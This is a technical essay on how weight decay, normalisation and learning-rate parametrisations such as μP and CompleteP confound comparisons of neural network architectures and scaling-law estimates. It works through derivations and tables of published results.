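Suppose the learning rate η is 0.001, the weight decay λ is 0.01, and two weights typically have gradients of size 1 and 0.01. At each step, Adam with coupled decay removes a fraction 0.00001 of the first weight and 0.001 of the second, 100 times as much. With decay alone, the first weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve and the second about 690. AdamW does not divide the decay term by the gradient size, so both weights lose the same fraction.

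| Optimiser | Per-step shrinkage | Gradients of size 1 | Gradients of size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηλ | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| SGD, momentum 0.9 | about 10ηλ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Adam, coupled decay | about ηλ/√ŝ | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| AdamW, PyTorch version | ηλ | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| AdamW, 2017 version | λ times the schedule's multiplier | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If every gradient in one network is ten times smaller than in another, Adam takes steps of about the same size in both, but coupled decay is ten times stronger in the network with the smaller gradients. Changing the loss from an average over 100 outputs to a sum makes coupled decay 100 times weaker, because it makes all the gradients 100 times larger.

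Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no strength of coupled decay is equivalent to decoupled decay in an adaptive optimiser. The adaptive step is $-\eta M g$, where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sqrt{\hat s}$. Coupled decay of strength $\lambda'$ removes $\eta\lambda' M\theta$ from the weights, and decoupled decay in its 2017 form removes $\lambda\theta$. These are equal for every $\theta$ only if $M$ is a multiple of the identity, which requires every weight to have the same gradient scale. In plain SGD, $M$ is the identity, so the two kinds of decay agree when $\lambda' = \lambda/\eta$.

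By that last equation, if some fixed shrinkage works best, the best coupled decay strength changes whenever the learning rate does, even in SGD. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths, and the best settings for SGD with coupled decay lay along a diagonal. Changing one setting alone could make the results worse even where changing both would have improved them. If an experimenter fixes λ for two networks and tunes only η, the search may include the best region for one network and miss it for the other.

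In Adam, coupled weight decay did no better than no decay. Decoupled decay brought Adam's best results close to those of SGD, and the best weight decay λ then depended much less on the learning rate η. The difference is easy to miss in code because PyTorch's AdamW function calls the Adam function with a flag for decoupled decay switched on.

Loshchilov and Hutter also found that the best decay strength falls as training gets longer. They suggested setting $\lambda = \lambda_{\text{norm}}\sqrt{b/(BT)}$, where $b$ is the batch size, $B$ the number of training examples and $T$ the number of epochs. By this rule, a network that trains for four times as many epochs should get half the decay. They offered the formula as one possibility based on a few experiments. Still, even for a single architecture, the same $\lambda$ can be too strong or too weak depending on the length of the run.

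### Normalisation makes weight decay act on the learning rate

Batch normalisation takes the weighted sum that enters a neuron, subtracts its mean over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. If the neuron's incoming weights double, the mean and standard deviation also double, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay cannot simplify the function that such a network computes, because shrinking the weights in front of a normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged. With layer normalisation, the function stays the same only if all the weights of the layer change by the same factor.

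The size of the weights still matters for training. Let $L$ be the loss, so that $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$\nabla L(\alpha w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla L(w),$$

so larger weights have smaller gradients. Now write the weight vector as $w = \rho u$, where $\rho$ is its length (its norm) and $u$ its direction. An SGD step without decay becomes

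$$w - \eta\nabla L(w) = \rho\left[\,u - \frac{\eta}{\rho^2}\nabla L(u)\right].$$

In a normalised network, only the direction of a weight vector affects the output. Under SGD with learning rate $\eta$, the direction of a weight vector of length $\rho$ changes as if the learning rate were $\eta/\rho^2$, which is called the effective learning rate. Adam cancels the scale of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\eta/\rho$. If two normalised networks train with SGD at $\eta = 0.1$ and their weight vectors have lengths 1 and 2, their effective learning rates are 0.1 and 0.025.

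Weight decay influences the effective learning rate by controlling $\rho$. Because a change in the length of $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient $g$ is always perpendicular to $w$. A gradient step therefore makes $w$ longer, while decay makes it shorter. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

When the two effects balance, the length stays constant, and solving for the relative step gives

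$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda - \eta^2\lambda^2} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The left side is the length of the gradient step as a fraction of the length of the weights. For small steps, it is also the angle in radians through which the weight vector turns. The right side does not contain the size of the gradient, so at equilibrium the speed of training depends only on η and λ. The equilibrium is stable because if the weights grow too long, their gradients shrink and decay removes more, so the length falls back.

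With a learning rate η of 0.1, raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increases the relative step from 0.0045 to 0.010. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 at the original λ has the same effect. So in a normalised network, a researcher who increases weight decay to prevent overfitting also makes the weights turn faster.

Van Laarhoven tested the link between the two settings on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. The best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to λ, as the formula implies, and for Adam it was proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. (The paper prints the equilibrium rate for SGD as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the formulas that it combines give $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.)

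That derivation assumed training had converged. In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the weights can reach equilibrium long before convergence. They assumed that ηλ is much smaller than 1 and that the average squared gradient, measured at unit weight length, stays roughly steady over a stretch of training. Under these assumptions, their bound on the squared error in the weights' length falls by a factor of $e$ about every $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is 25,000 steps in plain SGD and 2,500 with momentum of 0.9. An ImageNet epoch with batches of 256 takes about 5,000 steps, so a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe should spend most of its run near equilibrium.

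Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the corresponding formulas for other optimisers. The weight vector turns by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda}{1+\mu}} \ \text{ per step in SGD with momentum}, \qquad \sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} \ \text{ per step in AdamW}.$$

We can use these to compare the two ResNet-50 recipes from the opening section. The original SGD recipe turns the weights by 0.0032 per step, and the AdamW recipe, with $\beta_1$ at its usual 0.9, turns them by 0.0023, about 30% less.

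With Adam and coupled decay, the angle a layer's weights turn at each step depends on the size of the gradients, so layers can turn at very different speeds. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the fastest layer turned about 30 times as fast as the slowest under Adam, while under AdamW the layers turned at similar speeds. The layers' learning rates would have to differ by a factor of about 1,000 to produce a 30-fold difference in AdamW. AdamW's best validation accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than Adam's, and forcing the layers in Adam to turn at equal speeds roughly closed that gap.

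Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the whole account directly in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. They trained a batch-normalised ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 without decay, and after each epoch they rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had in a run with decay. Rescaling changes the network's effective learning rate but not its predictions. It recovered almost all the benefit of weight decay, and adding decay to the final layer, which has no normalisation after it, recovered the rest. Without either measure, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten in the first 50 epochs as the weights grew.

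### Networks without normalisation, and short runs

In a network without normalisation, the size of the weights changes the output. For example, in a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies the output by 0.9³, or about 0.73. Weight decay therefore limits the functions that the network can compute, as in the traditional account. The gradient is also no longer perpendicular to the weights. Kosson and colleagues treat its component along the weights as additional weight decay, which can be positive or negative, so a layer's effective weight decay differs from the λ that the experimenter chose.

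Weight decay λ mainly sets the speed of training in a normalised network but limits the size of the weights and outputs in an unnormalised one, so giving both the same λ is not the same intervention. This matters for the grokking experiments described later, in which results depend heavily on weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this can affect a comparison. They trained ResNet-32 and VGG16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' test accuracies with SGD and no augmentation.

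| Network | No weight decay | With weight decay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no normalisation | 83.20% | 84.87% | 1.67 |
| ResNet-32, no normalisation | 85.47% | 86.63% | 1.16 |
| VGG16, batch normalisation | 86.99% | 88.85% | 1.86 |
| ResNet-32, batch normalisation | 86.13% | 90.65% | 4.52 |

With batch normalisation, VGG16 led by 0.9 points when neither network had weight decay, and ResNet-32 led by 1.8 points when both had it. The 0.9-point lead could be chance, but the 2.7-point swing is harder to explain that way. When Zhang and colleagues added augmentation, however, ResNet-32 led in both conditions, by 1.2 points without decay and 1.8 points with it.

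Transformers fall between these cases. They contain normalisation layers, but the shortcut around each block carries a signal that the block's normalisation does not rescale, so changing the size of the weights still changes the output somewhat. Kosson and colleagues found that the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, often turned at close to the predicted speed anyway. Layer normalisation fixes the scale of a whole layer but not of each neuron, so neurons in the same layer can turn at different speeds. Evening out those speeds significantly raised the accuracy of a layer-normalised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

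The equilibrium formula also doesn't apply to runs that are too short to reach equilibrium. In AdamW, the gap between the squared length of the weights and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of about $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ per step. With PyTorch's defaults of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, about 82% of the gap remains after 10,000 steps. During that time, the initial size of the weights, which is usually part of the network's design, influences the effective learning rate more than λ does.

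Kosson and colleagues found a case like this in a small translation Transformer, where removing weight decay from AdamW left the score unchanged at 34.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When they modified the optimiser so that the weights turned at the equilibrium speed from the start, the score fell to 20.0 with the same η and λ, and light retuning restored it to 34.7. In other networks, removing weight decay did more harm. It lowered a small Vision Transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points and made GPT-2 training on Wikipedia text unstable. The tasks also differed, so these results don't isolate architecture, but they show that a decay setting may have no effect in one run and be essential in another.

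*Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) found the same shift within single runs. Early in training, loss curves overlap if the learning rate is the same, even when weight decay differs. Later, they overlap if the effective learning rate is the same.

### How much the settings matter for ResNet-50

The theory shows that the same settings can affect two networks differently, but experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost. Wightman and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay in A2, their 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50. All runs used the same seed, and the dashes mark combinations they did not report.

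| Learning rate | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | – | 78.24% | 78.47% |
| 0.003 | – | 79.16% | 79.28% |
| 0.005 | 79.66% | 79.85% | 79.73% |
| 0.008 | – | 79.63% | – |

At λ = 0.02, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 added 1.6 points, more than DeiT-S's largest lead over ResNet-50 under a shared recipe (1.2 points). Setting one network's learning rate 2.5 times too low could therefore create or hide a difference as large as those architecture papers report. Wightman and colleagues note that learning rates above 0.005 make training more likely to diverge.

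Weight decay mattered much less in this range. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 changed accuracy by between −0.12 and +0.23 points, and two runs that differ only in their seed typically differ by about 0.14. The stronger decay did better at the two lower learning rates and worse at 0.005, as one would expect if the product ηλ mattered, but the differences are too small to establish that it does.

Two runs in the grid have the same product of learning rate and weight decay, 0.00006, but their results differ. The run with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.03 scored 78.47%, and the run with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.02 scored 79.16%. The 0.7-point gap is about five times the typical difference between seeds. The optimiser is probably part of the reason. A2 uses LAMB, which scales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights, so decay has less influence on the relative step than in SGD or AdamW. The grid is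 therefore weak evidence that weight decay is unimportant for ResNet-50 under other optimisers.

### How far recipe effects carry over between networks

One grid for one network can't show whether another network would respond in the same way. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* addresses that question with 38 recipe changes, each of which splits a network's weights into groups and multiplies each group's learning rate by a factor of at most one. The correlation behind the partial agreement mentioned earlier compares how these changes ranked on the two architectures in each of the 190 pairs among 20 architectures, after one epoch of training on CIFAR-10.

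Removing the part that an effective rate could explain lowered the average correlation from 0.463 to 0.186, and the remaining agreement was positive in 145 of the 190 pairs. "Effective rate" here means a weighted average of the multipliers in a strategy, rather than $\eta/\rho^2$, and it counts strongly reduced groups more heavily than an ordinary average would. About 60% of the agreement between architectures came from the overall learning rate, and less of it from which layers got which rate.

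The networks differed greatly in how much the overall learning rate mattered. According to the fitted slopes, cutting the average rate to a tenth lowered one-epoch accuracy by about 4 points for a Vision Transformer and about 32 points for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The number of weights, the depth, the number of layers and the type of normalisation all failed to predict this sensitivity for a new architecture, so a researcher has to measure it with a few training runs.

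The starting learning rate also mattered. In a ten-epoch experiment on six architectures, cutting the learning rate of all weights uniformly by a strategy's average cut lowered accuracy in every network when the base rate was 0.01, by 2.9 points on average. At a base rate of 0.1, the same kind of cut raised accuracy in four of the six networks, and the average change across all six was a gain of 1.8 points. Whether a smaller learning rate helps depends on how far the current rate is from the best one for that network.

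These correlations probably overstate the disagreement a careful comparison would find. Results after one epoch are noisy, which lowers any rank correlation, and they mostly reflect how quickly each network starts to learn. In 100-epoch runs, the chosen strategy scored within 1.53 points of the tuned baseline, the paper's margin for practical equivalence, on two of three architectures. On the third, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt, it scored 2.4 points worse.

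### What to match instead of raw values

Matching the per-step shrinkage is the easiest improvement on matching λ. A researcher can calculate the shrinkage before training from the optimiser, the learning rate, λ and the momentum, and matching it removes differences that come only from conventions, such as those between the two versions of AdamW. However, this doesn't match the gradient steps, and with coupled decay in Adam each weight has its own per-step shrinkage.

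For two normalised networks, the equilibrium step is more informative, and it can also be calculated before training. It applies only to weights that receive decay and have reached equilibrium. Biases and the scaling factors in normalisation layers usually get no decay, so their steps depend on η alone. Kosson and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with many pairs of η and λ whose product was always 0.0005, which gave every pair the same equilibrium step. Accuracy still varied, partly because the biases changed too quickly at high learning rates. If the learning rate falls during training, the actual step also differs from the equilibrium step towards the end of the run, because the weights can't shrink fast enough to stay in equilibrium.

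Researchers can avoid these assumptions by recording the length of the weights during training and matching the effective learning rate at every step. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, using language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. They trained each model with several learning-rate schedules and adjusted the length of the weights to keep the ratio of learning rate to weight length the same across schedules. The median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025 across 26 comparisons. In one model, changing the seed for the initial weights or the data order produced differences of 0.011 and 0.016.

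The method also reproduced the effect of weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained one model with λ = 0.1 and another without decay, adjusting the learning rate of the second run to match the effective rate of the first. The losses differed by 0.0048 on average. But the match depended on the architecture. Removing a normalisation step inside the attention layers raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the learned scales of the remaining normalisation layers as well raised it to 0.018, which is larger than the differences between seeds.

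Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the training loss, and two runs with the same loss curve may still differ in their weights or in how well they perform on other tasks. Each of their comparisons also used two copies of the same network. The layers of two different architectures do not correspond one to one, so a researcher has to decide which layers to match or what average to take.

Another option is to fix the relative step directly, so that weight decay is not needed to control it. When Van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to unit length after every update, λ had almost no effect on the test error unless it was very large. Kosson and colleagues modified optimisers to hold the turning speed constant, and these performed about as well as the originals in most tests, sometimes after light retuning. Fixing the step gives the experimenter a controlled setting, but it changes the training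 recipe, so the results may not apply to networks trained in the usual way.

A researcher could also match how much each update changes a layer's output, since that is closer to what affects the network's behaviour than the change in its weights. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, express this as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|},$$

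where $Y$ is the layer's output, $W$ its weights, and the two $\alpha$ terms measure how closely the update and the weights line up with the layer's inputs. In their language models, the ratio of the two $\alpha$ terms fell to about 1 early in training, after which matching the relative change in the weights also matched the relative change in the outputs. They used this to carry learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones, and they describe the approach as a heuristic without guarantees.

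Even if two networks match exactly on one of these scales, they may not both be at their best settings, and finding those settings still takes a search for each network.

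## Comparing networks of different depth and width

If two networks differ only in size, a researcher may not need a full hyperparameter search for each. In hyperparameter transfer, the researcher tunes a small network and uses the result to calculate the settings for the large one. The best learning rate usually changes with size, so using the same rate for both can make extra depth or width look useless or harmful, even if the larger network would have done better at another rate.

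### One training step in a chain of weights

The simplest deep network is a chain of $L$ weights with one neuron per layer and no nonlinearity. For an input of 1, its output is the product $f = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L$. If every weight starts at 1, the output is 1 at any depth. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the loss is $\tfrac12(f-0.8)^2$. The gradient for each weight is the error, $f - 0.8 = 0.2$, times the product of the other weights, which is 1. An SGD step with learning rate $\eta = 0.5$ therefore lowers each weight by 0.1, and the output becomes $0.9^L$.

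| Learning rate | Output after one step, L = 2 | Output after one step, L = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.034 |
| 0.031 | 0.988 | 0.818 |

At the higher rate, the two-layer chain almost reaches the target, while the 32-layer chain overshoots so far that its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.29. At a rate 16 times lower, the 32-layer chain lands close to the target and the two-layer chain barely moves. An experimenter who tried only one rate would therefore conclude that depth hurts or that it helps, depending on the rate, even though either chain can reach the target of 0.8 in one step at a suitable rate.

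Lowering each weight by a small amount δ changes the output by about $L\delta$, because all $L$ changes move it in the same direction. The best learning rate for the chain therefore falls roughly as $1/L$. Adam has the same problem because it moves each weight by about η regardless of depth.

Width has a similar effect. A neuron with $n$ inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the $n$ products. With random starting weights, the products partly cancel, so the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$, but the changes a training step makes to them tend to have the same sign, so the sum of the changes grows as $n$. The sizes of the starting weights and the updates therefore need different corrections as a network gets wider.

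### The μP rules for width

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 using SGD. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. With the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest network performed very badly or diverged. They point out that many papers fix all hyperparameters when comparing a new network with a baseline, which assumes that the best settings do not depend on size or design.

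These networks used the standard parametrisation, the default in common software libraries. A parametrisation is a set of rules for choosing the starting weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers as a network grows. The standard one gives starting weights a variance of about $1/n$ and uses one learning rate for every layer.

A small example shows why using the same learning rate at every width fails. Let $f = V^\top U x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights, the entries of $U$ have variance 1 and those of $V$ have variance $1/n$. After one SGD step with a learning rate of 1, the output contains the term $\theta\,U^\top U x$, where $\theta$ depends on the data and does not grow with $n$. $U^\top U$ is the sum of $n$ squares that average about 1, so the first step changes the output of a network eight times as wide by about eight times as much.

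The maximal update parametrisation (μP) gives each type of layer its own scaling rule. Let $m$ be the width of the large network divided by the width of the small one on which the researcher tuned η.

| Weights | Starting variance | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and all biases | Same as standard | $\eta m$ | $\eta$ |
| Hidden weights | Same as standard, about $1/n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/m$ |
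| Output weights | Standard divided by $m$ | $\eta/m$ | $\eta/m$ |

In a Transformer, the word embeddings count as input weights, the matrices inside the attention layers and MLPs as hidden weights, and the layer that scores the next word as output weights. μP also divides each attention score, which is a dot product of two vectors of length $d$, by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, because the two vectors become correlated during training.

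Suppose a researcher finds that a learning rate of η = 0.001 is best with Adam at width 256 and wants to train a network of width 2,048, so $m = 8$. The input weights keep the rate of 0.001, the hidden and output weights use 0.000125, and the output weights start with one eighth of their standard variance.

In the two-layer example, μP divides the learning rate of $V$ by $n$, so the term that grew with $n$ becomes $\theta\,U^\top U x/n$, which no longer grows. More generally, under μP, one step changes the activations in each layer and the output by the same amount at any width. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192 when using μP.

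Tuning a single learning rate for each network does not solve the problem. In a wide Transformer with the standard parametrisation, the attention scores and outputs change too fast, while the word embeddings change at a rate that does not depend on width. A lower learning rate controls the scores but leaves the embeddings almost untrained. At width 8,192, a standard Transformer still had a higher training loss at its best learning rate than a μP Transformer, so a comparison with a narrower network would underrate the standard Transformer.

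*Tensor Programs V* also tuned a Transformer with about 40 million weights and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a baseline retrained with the model's original settings. The baseline was meant to rule out differences in code as a confound, but it was later found to use a different method for encoding word positions. The two runs also differed in numerical precision, so the 0.05 gap does not isolate the effect of the settings. For BERT-large, an older language model, transferred settings reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a published recipe, and training diverged when the small model's settings were copied without μP.

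### Extending the rules to depth

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running signal, and depth rules first multiply that output by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of blocks. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) derives that the squared size of the signal at the start of training grows as $(1 + L^{-2\alpha})^L$. With 100 blocks, this factor is about 14,000 for α = ¼, 2.7 for α = ½ and 1.01 for α = 1. The signal stays bounded as depth increases only if α is at least ½.

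In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed α = ½, with the Adam learning rate also divided by $\sqrt L$, and called this Depth-μP. At initialization, the $L$ blocks make random contributions of size $1/\sqrt L$, which partly cancel and add up to about 1. In a training step, each block changes the signal by about $1/L$, and these changes line up, so they also add up to about 1. Depth-μP therefore keeps the size of the signal and its change per step constant across depths. Any α between ½ and 1 can do this with a suitable learning rate, but Yang and colleagues preferred ½ because larger values make neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing. Their positive result covers blocks with a single weight matrix. For blocks with two or more, such as those in Transformers, they argued that the best settings must shift with depth whatever the value of α.

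Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, disagreed and proposed α = 1, which they call CompleteP. When a block multiplies its input by two weights in sequence, a training step changes the block's output through the change to each weight separately and through the product of the two changes. In a network with $L$ layers, the ratio of the product's effect to the separate effects is proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. With α = ½, going from 2 to 128 layers makes this ratio eight times smaller, so the best settings for the shallow network partly reflect an effect that is much weaker in the deep one. With α = 1, the ratio does not change with depth.

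The table gives the main rules for Adam, where $m$ is again the width ratio and $m_L$ is the depth of the large network divided by that of the small one.

| Setting | μP | Depth-μP (α = ½) | CompleteP (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each block | 1 | $1/\sqrt{m_L}$ | $1/m_L$ |
| Learning rate of hidden weights | $\eta/m$ | $\eta/(m\sqrt{m_L})$ | $\eta/m$ |

CompleteP also multiplies the weight decay of the hidden weights by $m$, so the fraction by which AdamW shrinks them per step doesn't change as the network grows.

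If each layer in the chain of weights has a shortcut and a multiplier of $1/L$ on its weight $w$, the output is $(1 + w/L)^L$. Lowering every $w$ from 1 to 0.9 then reduces the output by 7% at $L = 2$ and 9% at $L = 32$, compared with 19% and 97% in the plain chain.

### Measuring the effect of depth

Dey and colleagues tested the rules on language models with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and starting weight size stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. They then reconsidered the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that a ratio near 100 was best, and many later models followed this finding. But Kaplan's team used the standard parametrisation, so their deeper models may have had unsuitable settings. Dey and colleagues call this an important confounding variable in studies of the ratio.

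To measure it, they trained Transformers with about 1.5 billion weights, excluding embeddings, using settings tuned on a two-layer network. The table gives validation losses, where lower is better.

| Parametrisation | Width 1,984, 32 layers | Width 832, 179 layers | Cost of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| α = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

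CompleteP halved the penalty for the deep, narrow shape. Dey and colleagues estimated that it saved 11.8% of the computation compared with μP for the wider shape and 34.4% for the deeper one. The lowest width-to-depth ratio that stayed within 1% of the best loss was 11.8 with CompleteP and 38.7 with μP, though the best ratio was the same for both. These figures measure how well settings tuned at two layers carry over to deeper networks, and μP might have lost less if the team had retuned it at 179 layers.

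In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue for a much stronger conclusion, that adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss. At about 7 billion weights, their 64-layer network had a loss of 2.417 and their 32-layer network 2.298. But all 30 Transformers they trained had the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, and the same weight decay. In our chain of weights, a shared learning rate alone was enough to produce this pattern, so their experiment cannot distinguish between harm from the extra layers and a learning rate that was too high for the deeper networks.

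Other details weaken the result. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. These differences are small, and Fahim and Karim ran only one seed per network. They treat the fixed seed as removing chance, but networks of different shapes still start from different random weights. The paper also gives the 64-layer network 6.38 billion weights in one place and 7.08 billion in another. Its formula supports the lower figure, which makes the 64-layer network about 7% smaller than the 32-layer one.

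Their explanation is that gradients become too weak to train the earliest layers. But AdamW divides out the size of the gradient, so weak gradients alone would not make its updates small, although noisy gradients could still make them less useful.

Adding depth may still bring diminishing returns when a network's total size is fixed. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites both a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues that found this and the CompleteP result that the parametrisation can change how efficient deep models are.

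### Recent tests of transfer

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, December 2025) corrected some details of CompleteP and extended it to batch size and training length. For a batch four times as large, its rule doubles the AdamW learning rate and weight decay. For four times as many training steps at the same batch size, the rule halves both.

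In their experiments, with three seeds per setting, the best learning rate carried over across depth with both α = ½ and α = 1, which contradicts Dey and colleagues. The largest model had a slightly lower loss with α = ½. Their networks had an extra normalisation step inside the attention layers, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues reported. They note that the public CompleteP code sets one of Adam's constants differently from the value recommended in the CompleteP paper.

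They also tuned the settings separately for 13 types of module, such as the attention weights and the MLP weights, on a model with 50 million weights. The best single group of settings for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training as the separate settings to reach the same loss. When they transferred the separate settings to a model with about a billion weights and roughly 420 times as much computation, the speed-up was 27% (a figure caption gives 1.32 times). The separate settings still helped at the larger scale, but much of the gain was lost. If only one of two architectures were tuned this way, the effect of the tuning could look like a large architectural improvement.

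Complete Scion, a method from Pot and colleagues, extends the depth rules to the Scion optimiser. Scion controls the size of the update to each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam scales the update to each weight separately. The theory again supports a multiplier of $L^{-\alpha}$, with the learning rate scaled by $L^{\alpha-1}$. Pot and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred in a small GPT-style Transformer, in the Vision Transformer family DeiT on ImageNet, and in MLP-Mixer, a vision network built from MLPs, on CIFAR-10. The proofs assume that the weights stay aligned with their inputs and that updates do not cancel, and the team checked these assumptions experimentally.

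Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested networks that the μP theory does not cover. A state-space model (SSM) reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, and several recent language models combine SSM layers with attention. Seo and colleagues trained seven architectures, from pure SSMs to pure Transformers, at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024.

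| Parametrisation | Architectures whose best learning rate changed with width |
|---|---|
| Standard | 7 of 7 |
| μP without special rules for SSMs | 0 of 7 |
| μP with rules derived for SSMs | 6 of the 6 that contain SSM layers |

The best learning rate under plain μP was also the same in all 32 combinations of eight architectures and four depths, from 4 to 32 layers. Seo and colleagues credit AdamW, which evens out the very different gradient sizes in SSM and attention layers. On the hybrids, every parametrisation failed the usual test of a μP implementation, which checks whether activations stay the same size as width grows, so the test did not predict whether the learning rate would transfer.

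These results also matter for comparisons between designs, because with the standard parametrisation at width 256, the best learning rate was 0.01 for the pure SSM and 0.003 for the pure Transformer. Using either rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. With plain μP, a base rate of 1.0 was best for both.

The learning-rate grid was coarse, however, with neighbouring values about three times apart, and all runs used one seed. The best rate also depended on whether the team measured training or validation loss. On a small dataset that each run passed over about seven times, training loss was lowest at a rate of 1.0 and validation loss at 0.1. On the larger datasets, the two losses agreed on the best rate in 209 of 218 cases.

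Transfer is also approximate in other ways. *Tensor Programs V* found that it generally needed a small network with a width of at least 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps. The best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth, and the learning rate transferred across depth only in Transformers that normalise the input of each block. The paper did not expect weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) to transfer, because the right amount of regularisation also depends on the amount of data. CompleteP's decay rule keeps the per-step shrinkage of the weights constant, but the best amount of shrinkage may change as the network grows.

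### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the best size for a language model

The best-known disagreement about network size concerned how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Training a language model takes approximately $C = 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. For the same $C$, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $C^{0.5}$. With 100 times more computation, the first estimate implies a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the second implies increasing both tenfold.

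Kaplan's estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. They suspected that their estimate differed from Kaplan's because Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's method on 16 models with 5 million to 901 million weights, then corrected one feature at a time. Their starting exponent was higher than Kaplan's 0.73 because Kaplan's team originally found 0.88 and lowered it after estimating the effect of its large batches. The table gives the exponent after each correction on two collections of web text.

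| Change, added to those above it | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Scale the warmup with model size | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Decay the learning rate over each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer takes about 10% of the compute in the larger models but up to 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understated the compute that small models used. Kaplan's team also gave every model the same warmup, raising the learning rate from near zero over about 1.57 billion tokens, and for some small models the best training length was shorter than that. In the last step, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and Adam's $\beta_2$ by model size. Kaplan's fixed batch was so large that the best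 small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

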